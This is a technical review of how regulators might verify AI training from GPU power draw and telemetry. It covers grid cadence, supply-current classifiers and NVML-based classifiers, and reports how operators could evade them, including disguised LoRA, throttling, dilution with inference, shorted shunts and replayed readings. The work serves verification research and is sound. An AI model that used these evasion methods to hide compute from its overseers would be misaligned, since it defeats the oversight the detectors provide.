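When a model is trained on many chips, each chip usually processes its own part of the batch, and then all the chips combine their gradients before any chip can start the next step. A chip that finishes early has to wait. The whole cluster therefore alternates between computing and communicating, and its power draw rises during computing and falls during communication. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply to smooth these swings, says that an H100's draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds when communication starts.

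Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the variations add up. If 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts in step, the building's load varies by 2 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels, and the total typically varies by about 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts.

Power planners noticed the difference before anyone proposed using it for verification. In 2023, Patel and colleagues studied language-model clusters in the cloud. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), Patel's team found that training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the peaks coincided. Inference servers also had high peaks, but at different times, so about 21% went unused.

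How often the load rises and falls depends on the length of a training step. A common figure is 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, but this range is a modelling assumption, not a measurement. Ko and Zhu (2025) chose it in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* because reports from grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They assume that computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and that power drops by 30% on average during the rest, a much shallower dip than the one in *EasyRider*. The difference may be partly due to how much communication the operator overlaps with computing, because chips that keep computing while data is sent don't go idle.

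Some large runs are probably slower than Ko and Zhu's range. Consider a 400-billion-parameter model that trains on 16 million tokens per step, using 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The arithmetic for one step takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) / (16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 seconds,

which means a cadence of about 0.17 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. There can also be faster rhythms inside a step: *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase. A detector that searched only between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz could miss the main cycle of a very large run.

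The cadence also drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* collects evidence from production clusters that overheating, busy processors and congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day add another 1–2%.

Inference servers don't need to wait for one another. Each one also uses continuous batching, adding new requests and removing finished ones after every token. The work per token therefore keeps changing, which spreads the power variation over a wide band of frequencies instead of concentrating it at one. User traffic still rises by day and falls at night on all the servers at once, but much too slowly to be confused with a training step.

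### Measurements on real clusters

Measurements of multi-GPU machines support parts of this account. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s while it fine-tuned a model that combines an image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, compared with 1.86 when idle and 8.43 in a stress test. Training power can vary with batch size even for a single network. When they trained an image-recognition network, the server drew 4.68 kilowatts with smaller batches and 6.26 with larger ones. They took one reading a minute, which is far too slow to show a cadence.

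Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, added public data from runs on several servers, with readings about every two seconds. They found that power draw fluctuates differently for transformers than for image-recognition networks, in a way characteristic of transformers. Readings that far apart can only capture cycles longer than about four seconds.

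Vercellino and colleagues measured power every tenth of a second, fast enough to follow a one-second cycle. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on between 2 and 16 servers, each with four H100s. Power alternated between computing and low-activity periods at every server count, and the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, it would have grown only with the square root of that number, so this is good evidence that the chips' power draw rose and fell together, at least for up to 64 chips. However, the setup kept part of the training data structures in the servers' main memory, and moving them back and forth caused some of the low-activity periods. Power might fluctuate less in a run without these transfers.

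They also measured inference with a 70-billion-parameter model on one server, whose power draw levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 prompts a second. They used their profiles to simulate whole data centres with every server busy. The data centre running training and fine-tuning peaked at about 73% of its rated power, and the one running inference peaked at 80%.

Power traces also depend on how the operator divides the model among chips. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on four H100s in two ways. The four power traces rose and fell almost together when each GPU held a full copy of the model, but peaked one after another when each held a quarter of the layers and the GPUs took turns. Large runs often combine both methods, so their chips' power draw is less synchronized than the simplest description of synchronous training implies. None of these datasets covers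 a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Where the two categories overlap

LoRA removes part of what makes training distinctive. The original weights stay frozen, so the chip can skip computing their gradients, and the backward pass needs only about as much arithmetic as the forward pass instead of twice as much. The update is also much smaller, because the optimizer changes only a small set of added weights. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning had broadly similar power levels and similar step times. Gargiulo and Kulp made 170 recordings of ordinary LoRA. When they mixed LoRA with inference to disguise it, the update was still visible as a dip, although it took up only about 1% of a five-second recording. The results of Vercellino and colleagues suggest that the cadence across servers can also persist under LoRA.

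With gradient accumulation, the chip processes several small batches and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. It still runs a full backward pass for each batch, but updates are rarer. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded this for all 17 models, but they chose the number of small batches so that every five-second window contained at least one complete update. If an operator updated once a minute, a randomly timed five-second window would overlap an update only about 8% of the time. A detector would then have to recognise the alternation of forward and backward passes, or record for longer. On a cluster, the chips may also exchange gradients only before an update, which would make those exchanges rarer by the same factor.

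Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training within a single run. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the operator trains the model on the results. By the formulas above, generating a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes 6*N*. But decode leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle much of the time. If it performs a tenth as many operations per second as training, generation takes 20 units of time for every 6 of training, or 77% of the total, even if the operator trains on every answer. On a chip that alternates between the two, most short windows would contain ordinary decode, and the rest would show the normal phases of a training step. If the operator uses separate chips for each job, the ones that generate answers should look like inference servers. The cadence in the building's power draw would also be weaker, since only the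 training chips contribute to it. The datasets of Gargiulo and Kulp, Wang and colleagues, and Vercellino and colleagues contain no reinforcement learning, so these expectations are based on how it works, not on measured traces.

Generating synthetic data is inference. The chip performs the same computation whether the text goes to a user or into a training set, so power readings can't distinguish the two. At most, the timing might offer a hint, because an operator working through a fixed list of prompts can keep the chips busy day and night. The closest measurement is probably the batch inference test by Vercellino and colleagues, in which a server received all its prompts at once. Power rose quickly and then held steady or declined as the server worked through them. Summarising a large archive for a customer would produce much the same power pattern.

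Training across several sites is easier to recognise on a chip than from the grid. With some methods, each site completes many steps before exchanging results with the others. Each building would then keep a cadence, but the sites would not stay synchronised, so a meter on one building could detect only that site's share of the run. In fully asynchronous training, chips or small groups of chips send in their updates whenever they are ready. Their power swings would then partly cancel, as they do in inference, and the building could lose its cadence altogether. Each chip would still run forward and backward passes, as well as updates if the operator keeps the optimizer on the chip. The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cover only synchronous training, and the multi-server LoRA runs of Vercellino and colleagues were also synchronous, so neither gives direct evidence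 of how much of the signal would remain.

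## Classifying one GPU's work from its supply current

Forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates produce different patterns in a GPU's supply current, so a program might recognise training from the current alone. Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier to do this for a single H200 NVL, then tried to fool it with disguised training. Kimpson later tried their method on his own recordings, with much less reassuring results.

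### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, at about 10 million samples a second. They used seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Fifteen are dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. They recorded each model ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three kinds of training (full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation), for a total of 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training.

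The other 250 recordings cover 25 workloads labelled non-AI, with ten recordings each. One is an idle GPU. Most of the rest repeat a single operation, such as sorting a list, copying memory, computing a Fourier transform or multiplying matrices. Matrix multiplication is also the main operation in AI work, so this class shows whether the classifier can tell a language model from the operations it is built from. It gives less evidence of whether the classifier would recognise a scientific program such as a climate model, which would combine many operations.

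Each recording came from a separate run with a freshly loaded model, so one recording could not influence the next. The workloads ran in a continuous loop, so honest inference in this dataset never pauses for lack of requests, unlike inference on a server with real users.

### From a trace to a verdict

A five-second recording contains about 49 million samples. The classifier reduces them to 30 numbers, called features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal. Fourteen of them measure how the signal's power is spread over frequency. The bands start at 20 Hz, and each begins about 2.5 times higher than the one before. If P(k) is the power in band k, the feature is

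P(k) / P(total).

Doubling the current throughout the recording multiplies every P by four and leaves the ratio unchanged. A slightly more sensitive probe would therefore give the same features, and an operator could not change them by scaling the whole signal down evenly.

Eight more features summarise the spectrum's shape. They include its centre and spread, how evenly the power is distributed, and the shares of power below 2 kHz and above 200 kHz.

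The remaining eight describe the signal's two-millisecond envelope. Some of these use autocorrelation, which compares the envelope with a delayed copy of itself. If a training step takes 0.8 seconds, the two match best at a delay of 0.8 seconds, which gives the classifier the cycle's length and a measure of how regular it is. Others record how sharply the envelope peaks, how long it is quiet, as a share of the total time, and how often it switches between quiet and active.

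Two random forests then classify the recording. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether more than a certain share of the power lies below 2 kHz. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the labelled recordings, and the forest combines the trees' votes. One forest decides whether the recording shows AI work. If it does, the other decides whether the work is training or inference. The forests can therefore miss training by classifying it as either non-AI work or inference.

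### Testing on models the classifier has not seen

Ten recordings of the same model resemble one another, so a classifier trained on nine of them could label the tenth correctly just by recognising the model. To prevent this, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test set. They averaged the results over four different divisions and two random seeds. The classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

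They also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. For each class, precision is the share of recordings given that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's recordings that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The macro average gives training, inference and non-AI work equal weight, although the dataset has three times as many recordings of training as of inference.

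The accuracy and macro-F1 do not determine the false-alarm rate. The unrounded accuracy of 96.6% means about 32 errors in 930 recordings. If all 32 were inference recordings labelled as training, the macro-F1 would be 0.955 and the false-alarm rate on inference would be 19%. Both scores would be the same if the classifier had instead mislabelled 16 training recordings and 16 non-AI recordings as inference, but there would be no false alarms. This difference matters more than the overall accuracy to a verifier monitoring a hall of inference servers.

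### What a cheaper meter could do

Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate of the honest recordings and repeated the test to see whether the verifier needs such a fast digitiser. At about 38,000 samples a second, the classifier lost the six highest frequency bands but still reached 94.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.928. Accuracy was only 92.1% at twice that rate, so differences of two or three points between sampling rates may be partly chance.

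Cheap meters can almost reach these sampling rates. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter that takes 20,000 samples a second and costs less than €100 in components. Components for 10,000 such meters would cost under €1 million, compared with $300 million for 10,000 H100s. The meter also measures voltage and steady current, so it could supply the energy readings that a Rogowski coil cannot. A commercial alternative, the PMD, costs $60 and samples internally 34,000 times a second, but its own software reports only ten readings a second.

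Both meters sample more slowly than the lowest rate in the test, but the loss would probably be small because the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Noise may be a bigger problem. The thinned-out recordings came from a laboratory-grade digitiser, whereas the 10-ampere version of the open-source meter has about 4 watts of peak-to-peak noise. The classifier relies on the ripple, which is much smaller than the load, so this noise could matter even though it is tiny compared with a 600-watt load.

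Manifund's funding proposal *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a planned test on cheaper equipment, a rig of six consumer RTX 3090 cards with several kinds of external sensor. It budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil, $5 for each Hall sensor and $200 for a multi-channel converter.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp next recorded training that they had disguised as inference. They tried four kinds of disguise on all seventeen models and made ten recordings of each combination, or 680 in total. Their "genuine" classifier learned only from undisguised work, while a "hardened" classifier also learned from examples of disguised training, labeled as training.

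The researchers hardened the classifier on three disguises, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each disguise, because testing it on disguises it had been trained on would reveal little about how it handles a new one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) had argued for this kind of test with image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, after finding that existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, applied the same procedure to on-board telemetry and detected 92.2% of disguised training on average.

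The table shows the share of training recordings that each version of the classifier detected. The last column shows the loss of training speed compared with honest full fine-tuning. The researchers measured this loss on four of the models.

| Training | Genuine | Hardened, new disguise | Hardened, new model | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Chunked optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
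| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with a rule for the update | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

Hardening worked well against three of the four disguises, even when the classifier's training data had no examples of the disguise being tested. Diluted LoRA was the exception, but the classifier did much better on it after training on examples from other models. This suggests that an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar model. None of the tests combined the two, although a verifier inspecting a frontier developer could easily face a new disguise on a model that nobody outside the company has recorded.

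The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the seventeen models. An interval as wide as 48–88% implies that the detection rates for individual models have a standard deviation of roughly 40 percentage points, close to the maximum possible. The classifier therefore probably caught diluted LoRA almost every time on some models and almost never on others.

This limits what a verifier could gain by watching for longer. If every five-second window had an independent 48% chance of detection, five windows would catch the training 96% of the time. But if the classifier consistently misses a particular model, more windows of that model will add little. An operator who knew which models the classifier missed could face a risk of detection much lower than the average detection rate.

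The disguises slow training. A 28% loss of speed makes a run take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take 3.3 times as long, unless the operator adds chips. Diluted LoRA was 34% slower than full fine-tuning on the largest of the four models and 69% slower on the smallest. Undisguised LoRA is much faster than full fine-tuning, so these figures understate how much the disguise slows it. LoRA also limits what the model can learn. These drawbacks might deter a company trying to keep up with competitors, but a state with spare chips could probably accept them.

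### Searching for the optimizer update

The forests miss diluted LoRA because their features describe the whole five seconds, and the optimizer update takes only about 1% of that time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a "rescue rule" that looks for a single update in recordings the classifier has labelled as inference.

The rule calculates the envelope *e* over half-millisecond frames and smooths it with a 20-millisecond rolling average. It then compares the lowest point of the smoothed envelope with the median of the original:

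dip depth = 1 − min(smoothed *e*) / median(*e*).

A steady signal gives a depth near 0. If the signal briefly falls to a third of its usual level, the depth is about 0.67. A pause in the work can also cause a dip, so the rule checks the signal's frequencies in the 20 milliseconds around the lowest point. During an update, most of the signal's power is below 10 kHz, while an idle chip produces mainly higher-frequency noise. The rule changes the label to "training" if the dip is deep enough and more than half the power is below 10 kHz.

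The researchers used only honest recordings to choose the depth threshold, taking the lowest value at which the rule relabelled none of those the classifier had correctly left unflagged. For the hardened classifier tested on a new disguise, the threshold was 0.32, and detection of diluted LoRA rose from 48–88% to at least 98%.

The rule is designed to cause no extra false alarms on the recordings used to set its threshold, so a fairer test counts false alarms on other honest recordings. In that test, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the genuine classifier. It added 2.5 points for the hardened classifier when facing a new disguise and 1.4 points when facing a new model. An extra 2.5 points would mean 18 more false alarms an hour on each chip, or 180,000 an hour across 10,000 chips, on top of those from the forests.

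The 98% figure is also weaker evidence than the held-out results in the rest of that column. The forests had no examples of diluted LoRA, but the researchers knew how it worked and designed the rule to catch it. It is still unknown whether the rule would help against a disguise its designers had not thought of.

The rule also needs a faster meter than the forests do. A meter taking 20,000 samples a second records nothing above 10 kHz, so all of the measured power would be below 10 kHz and the check for idle pauses would never exclude anything. A verifier using the €100 meter would need another way to distinguish an update from a pause.

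### One GPU, fixed disguises and no decode

All the recordings came from one card. Chips and boards of the same design differ slightly in their electrical properties, and *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on one device often fail on another. *s-MDM* (2026) calls this the portability problem and attributes it to manufacturing variation, differences in circuit-board wiring and changes in noise. In one experiment the review covers, training on recordings from four devices instead of one raised accuracy on an unseen device to 99.9%.

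Much of that research concerns attacks that extract secrets from fine details of the signal. The broad features used to recognise training may carry over better to new devices. Some methods adapt a classifier to a new device using unlabelled recordings from it. Attackers often can't get these recordings beforehand, but a verifier with a probe on the chip could collect many. The operator would still decide what the chip ran during those recordings.

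Gargiulo and Kulp also did not adjust the disguises in response to the classifier's decisions, and they describe the tests as initial insights, not a comprehensive evaluation. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a forum post from 2026, argues that tests should assume by default that the operator knows how the detector works, because states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting it before signing an agreement. The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the measurement times secret. That would make it harder for an operator to comply only while the probe is recording, but would not help against a disguise used all the time.

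The inference recordings also contained only prefill-like work and no decode. This could be a particular problem for the rescue rule, because decode and the optimizer update are both memory-bound. A short stretch of decode between two long prompts might produce a dip that the rule would count as an update. If so, ordinary serving could cause many more false alarms than these recordings suggest.

### The classifiers on new recordings

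Kimpson recorded prefill and decode separately, so he could test the two forests on both. He downloaded all 1,610 published recordings, reduced them to 200,000 samples a second, and refitted the genuine and hardened classifiers using the published recipe with 25 features. The copies were close but did somewhat worse on the original recordings, with 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate probably explains only part of the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp still had 94.9% accuracy at 153,000 samples a second.

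Kimpson then ran both copies on his own recordings, which came from the same type of card and probe but a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. In three of the recorded runs, training and inference shared the GPU. The table shows the share of windows that each classifier labelled as training.

| Recorded work | Genuine | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
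| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, run 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, run 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, run 3 | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers recognised honest training perfectly. The genuine classifier missed every window of a 14-minute run of hidden training. The hardened classifier caught that run but also flagged every window of permitted prefill as training, so it would continuously flag any chips that an operator used only for prefill.

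It is surprising that the hardened classifier mistook new prefill recordings for training, because prefill is the one kind of inference that the original recordings contained. A plausible explanation is that much of the disguised training consisted of ordinary inference. Hardening makes the classifier label such recordings as training, which moves the boundary towards honest inference, and the new prefill recordings may have fallen on the wrong side. If so, some of the extra detections came from a shift that also caused false alarms, which detection rates on disguised training don't measure.

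An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate on one kind of work. Before interpreting the results, Kimpson required each classifier to flag at least 80% of honest training and at most 20% of declared inference. The hardened classifier passed, flagging 16.7% of inference, because his data contained five times as many decode windows as prefill windows. A verifier should therefore set a separate false-alarm limit for each kind of permitted work.

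The perfect result on decode is also hard to interpret. Neither classifier's training data included decode, so they may have classified it correctly as inference, or their first forest may have misclassified it as non-AI work. Either outcome would count as "not training" in the table.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the change of model and how much from the measurements. Kimpson applied an anti-alias filter when he resampled the published recordings, but his own recordings had none, so the two sets differ above about 10 kHz. He also had only one run of prefill and one of each type of shared work, too few to estimate how often such failures would occur.

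A further experiment suggests that these errors can occur even without a change of chip or probe. Kimpson made 300 new recordings following the published design, on the same GPU and probe as his other data, and trained another classifier on them. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.933 on held-out recordings of the same kind. With an alarm threshold set on his declared decode and idle recordings, it flagged all the prefill but only 0.6% of the hidden training that the genuine classifier had missed. A classifier trained on data that included his prefill flagged only 4% of it, but this test used recordings from its training data.

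The original test showed that the method also works on other models of similar size when they run in the same way. To rely on it in a data centre, a verifier would also need evidence that it works under the operator's actual serving conditions, including the lengths of prompts and replies, the number of simultaneous requests and the pauses between them. Training it on more models would not provide that evidence if they all ran the same inference loop.

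## Using the sensors already on the board

Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs measure their own power draw, so a verifier could collect readings from the driver through NVML instead of using probes. These readings typically change about ten times a second, which is too slow to show an optimizer update. But NVML also provides information that probes on a power cable can't, such as how much memory a program occupies. The main weakness of this approach is that the readings reach the verifier through software the operator controls.

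### From the shunt to the driver

For *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour took several NVIDIA cards apart to find the power sensor. Current from the power connectors flows through small shunt resistors on its way to the voltage regulators. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across the shunts, and the driver reports the result in watts. The oldest cards and some cheaper ones have no shunts and at best estimate power from how active the chip's circuits are.

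Overclockers have defeated this sensor by shorting its shunts, so that the card measures less current than it is drawing and exceeds its power limit. An operator could do the same to hide energy use from a verifier, and inspecting the card's software would not reveal it.

*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages between the chip and whoever is monitoring it. The sensor takes a measurement, the driver publishes the latest value, and the monitoring program reads it, each at its own rate. Reading the value does not trigger a new measurement, so a program that polls a thousand times a second may get the same number many times. On AMD's MI250X, one reading covers two processor dies, so the verifier can't tell which of them did the work.

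### What the readings miss

Yang's team tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a load that switched on and off in a controlled pattern. The V100 updated its power reading every 20 milliseconds, and newer cards updated theirs every 100 milliseconds. By default, an H100 reports its average power over the past second. NVIDIA added a more immediate reading in 2023, but van der Vlugt and colleagues note that it still changes only about ten times a second.

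NVIDIA's documentation used to list the sensor's accuracy as within 5 watts. When Yang's team checked some of the cards against an external meter, the error grew with power and was usually within 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. NVIDIA's documentation now suggests 5% as well, according to Vercellino and colleagues. For each card, reported power rose almost perfectly linearly with true power, so the sensor is reliable for comparing two workloads on the same card. Readings from two cards doing identical work may still differ by several per cent.

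The gaps in time are harder to correct. For the more immediate reading, the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds and miss whatever the chip does in the other 75. When a load on an A100 repeated every 100 milliseconds, the measured energy varied with a standard deviation of up to 30%, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor measured. Yang's team cut this to below 5% by inserting short pauses, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle. A verifier can't insert pauses into the operator's work, so it has to rely on the work drifting in and out of step with the sensor. Most training probably does, because its steps vary in length. The GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, measures its GPU for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds, and its "instant" GPU reading also includes the processor's power.

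Careless collection of the readings can cause larger errors than any of the problems above. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image-recognition networks on a server with four H100s and compared the GPU's energy readings with those from a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. For single passes through the training data, the correlation was only 0.64 because samples were missing. Their script requested readings through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool, and in 39% of the passes it collected ten or fewer when it should have collected over a hundred. In a smaller follow-up that called NVML directly, the correlation was 0.99. This is encouraging for a verifier, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error, such as a sensor that always reads 5% low.

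Many data-centre GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. The average power between two readings of this counter is

P = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter because one-second averages blur short stretches of decode. According to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), data-centre cards have the counter but many workstation and consumer cards do not. A running total is also the natural starting point for estimating how much computation ran. But if the counter sums the same part-time measurements, it will have the same gaps, so a verifier should test it against an external meter first.

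### Classifying work once a second

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a classifier that reads nine NVML signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on six data-centre GPU models and three consumer ones. Of these runs, 867 were training (nearly half of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

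One reading a second can't show the forward and backward passes of a short training step. Operations per byte of memory traffic don't reliably identify training either. On an H100, 101 of the 286 inference configurations that Rahman and Tajdari examined did as many per byte as training does. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the signals change. It reduces each 30-second window to 166 features, including the average and spread of each signal, how well some signals match delayed copies of themselves, and how fast memory fills up. A random forest of 400 trees then classifies the window as training or not. They also describe a two-stage version whose second stage separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator couldn't fool that stage just by running training at the power level of inference.

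Across all nine GPU models, the forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. No run was split between the data used to fit the classifier and the data used to test it, but the same workload usually ran several times, so the classifier was often tested on workloads it had been fitted to. In a stricter test that held out one undisguised workload at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Neither figure measures how well the classifier works on a kind of disguise that was absent from the data used to fit it.

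The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips if it had been trained on a variety of others. When trained on data from eight GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth, whichever model was left out. A classifier trained on only one data-centre model scored above 90% on any other data-centre model, but one trained on only a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A verifier should therefore be wary of results from a cheap test bench of gaming cards. The nine-model test varied the chip but not the workloads, most of which were already in the training data from other hardware.

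### Twenty families of disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. This produced twenty families of disguise, which the table groups into broad classes. The third column shows how often a classifier trained only on undisguised work detected each class. The last column shows the average detection rate for each family after retraining the classifier on the other families.

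| Class of disguise | Families | Before hardening | Hardened, new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combinations of these | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
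| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 2 | – | 43–87% |

The average over the first eighteen families is 95.2%, and it drops to 92.2% when the two families that exploit knowledge of the classifier are included. These averages weight every family equally, but an operator would choose whichever best evaded the classifier. The classifier did worst on a disguised form of LoRA, which it detected only 43% of the time. LoRA was also the hardest case for the current probe on the H200.

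In those last two families, the attacker had studied the previous round's classifier, not the one used in the final test. Against the classifier it had studied, it escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and steals its classifier. But if rival states both inspect the detector before signing an agreement, this kind of access may be normal.

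The multi-GPU results matter most for large training runs, and they are the best in the table. Rahman and Tajdari think communication between the chips distinguishes training from inference. Their nine signals don't include NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs that carries much of this traffic, so the classifier must be detecting the traffic indirectly. The largest machine in the tests had eight GPUs, so it is not yet known whether the advantage persists in a cluster of thousands.

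### Three hundred false flags

Suppose a verifier runs this classifier on 10,000 chips, all doing permitted work, and classifies each chip every 30 seconds. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 306 false flags per round, or roughly 880,000 a day.

Suppose that 100 of the chips are secretly training. The classifier flags 99 of them, along with about 303 of the other 9,900. Only about one flag in four is correct, even though the classifier is right 97% of the time on permitted work. Flags are less reliable when violations are rarer, so if only ten chips were training, about one flag in thirty would be correct.

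The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags on the same chip. If each window's errors were independent of the last, the expected number of honest chips with *k* false flags in a row would be

10,000 × 0.0306ᵏ,

or about nine chips for two flags and 0.3 for three. Three in a row would still catch ordinary training 97% of the time. For the hardest disguise, at 43% per window, it would catch only 8%, so counting flags over a longer period would work better. In an hour of 120 windows, an honest chip would collect about four flags and a chip running that disguise about 51. The verifier could separate the two easily.

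None of this works if the errors keep occurring on the same chips. If 2% of the chips run a kind of inference that the classifier always mistakes for training, and the rest are wrongly flagged about 1% of the time, the overall error rate is still about 3%. But 200 chips running only inference will each have three flags in a row, and 120 in a row after an hour.

Real errors seem to be closer to this second case. Rahman and Tajdari varied the window length from 5 seconds to 2 minutes, and accuracy rose only from about 98.2% to at most 99%. If errors were independent from moment to moment, a window 24 times as long should have removed nearly all of them. Kimpson's test of the current-probe classifiers also suggests this, since one of them flagged every window of permitted prefill.

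Inspectors could visit the 200 chips, find out what they are running and add those workloads to the permitted examples. This would stop the false alarms, but it might also cause the classifier to miss training that resembles those workloads. The 3.06% figure may be too low for a real data centre, because Rahman and Tajdari's recordings include no inference servers with many simultaneous users.

### Learning from training alone

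A verifier might also want to confirm that a declared training run really is one, for example when an operator reports it under a licence. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a one-class method on a single GPU. The method is fitted only to power readings of Llama models in training, and then measures how far other recordings are from these examples.

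Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. The method therefore recognises the kind of training that produces modern chatbots, rather than training in general. It could suit a licence for such a run, but it is less useful for enforcing a ban, because a workload far from the examples could be inference, another kind of training or disguised training.

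### Forged and replayed readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. If an operator trained a model while replaying readings recorded during inference, even an accurate classifier would label the workload as inference.

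Rahman and Tajdari accept this. They distinguish a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only its own programs, from an operator, who controls the whole machine. A cloud provider can read its own hardware's counters, and a tenant can't forge them, so the method could already help an honest provider spot tenants who disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari say the results against an operator depend on protections that the software alone cannot supply.

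One of these is a protected read path, which lets the monitor get the values from firmware that the operator can't alter. Another is signed telemetry. The chip signs its readings with a built-in key, as a sealed meter would, and includes a fresh number from the verifier so that old readings can't be passed off as new ones. The monitoring program also needs protection, or the operator could replace it with one that labels everything inference.

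Existing chips lack this complete chain. Firmware updates might supply part of it on some models, but Monfared and colleagues, like Baker and colleagues, doubt that such protections will withstand attack. Monfared's team cites cheap attacks on the H100's confidential-computing mode. Even a secure signature would not reveal that someone had shorted the shunts, just as it would not reveal a displaced coil on an external meter.

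### Checking against an external meter

An external meter works with unmodified chips. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with one consumer GPU, plugged into a smart plug that reported the computer's power every second. In 13 undisguised runs, the two readings followed

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts,

with a typical error of 38 watts. The slope is close to one, so the GPU's sensor tracked changes in its power well. Several disguises also gave themselves away at the plug. They kept the computer's main processor busy, and the power that the GPU didn't account for rose from 68–80 watts to 180–230.

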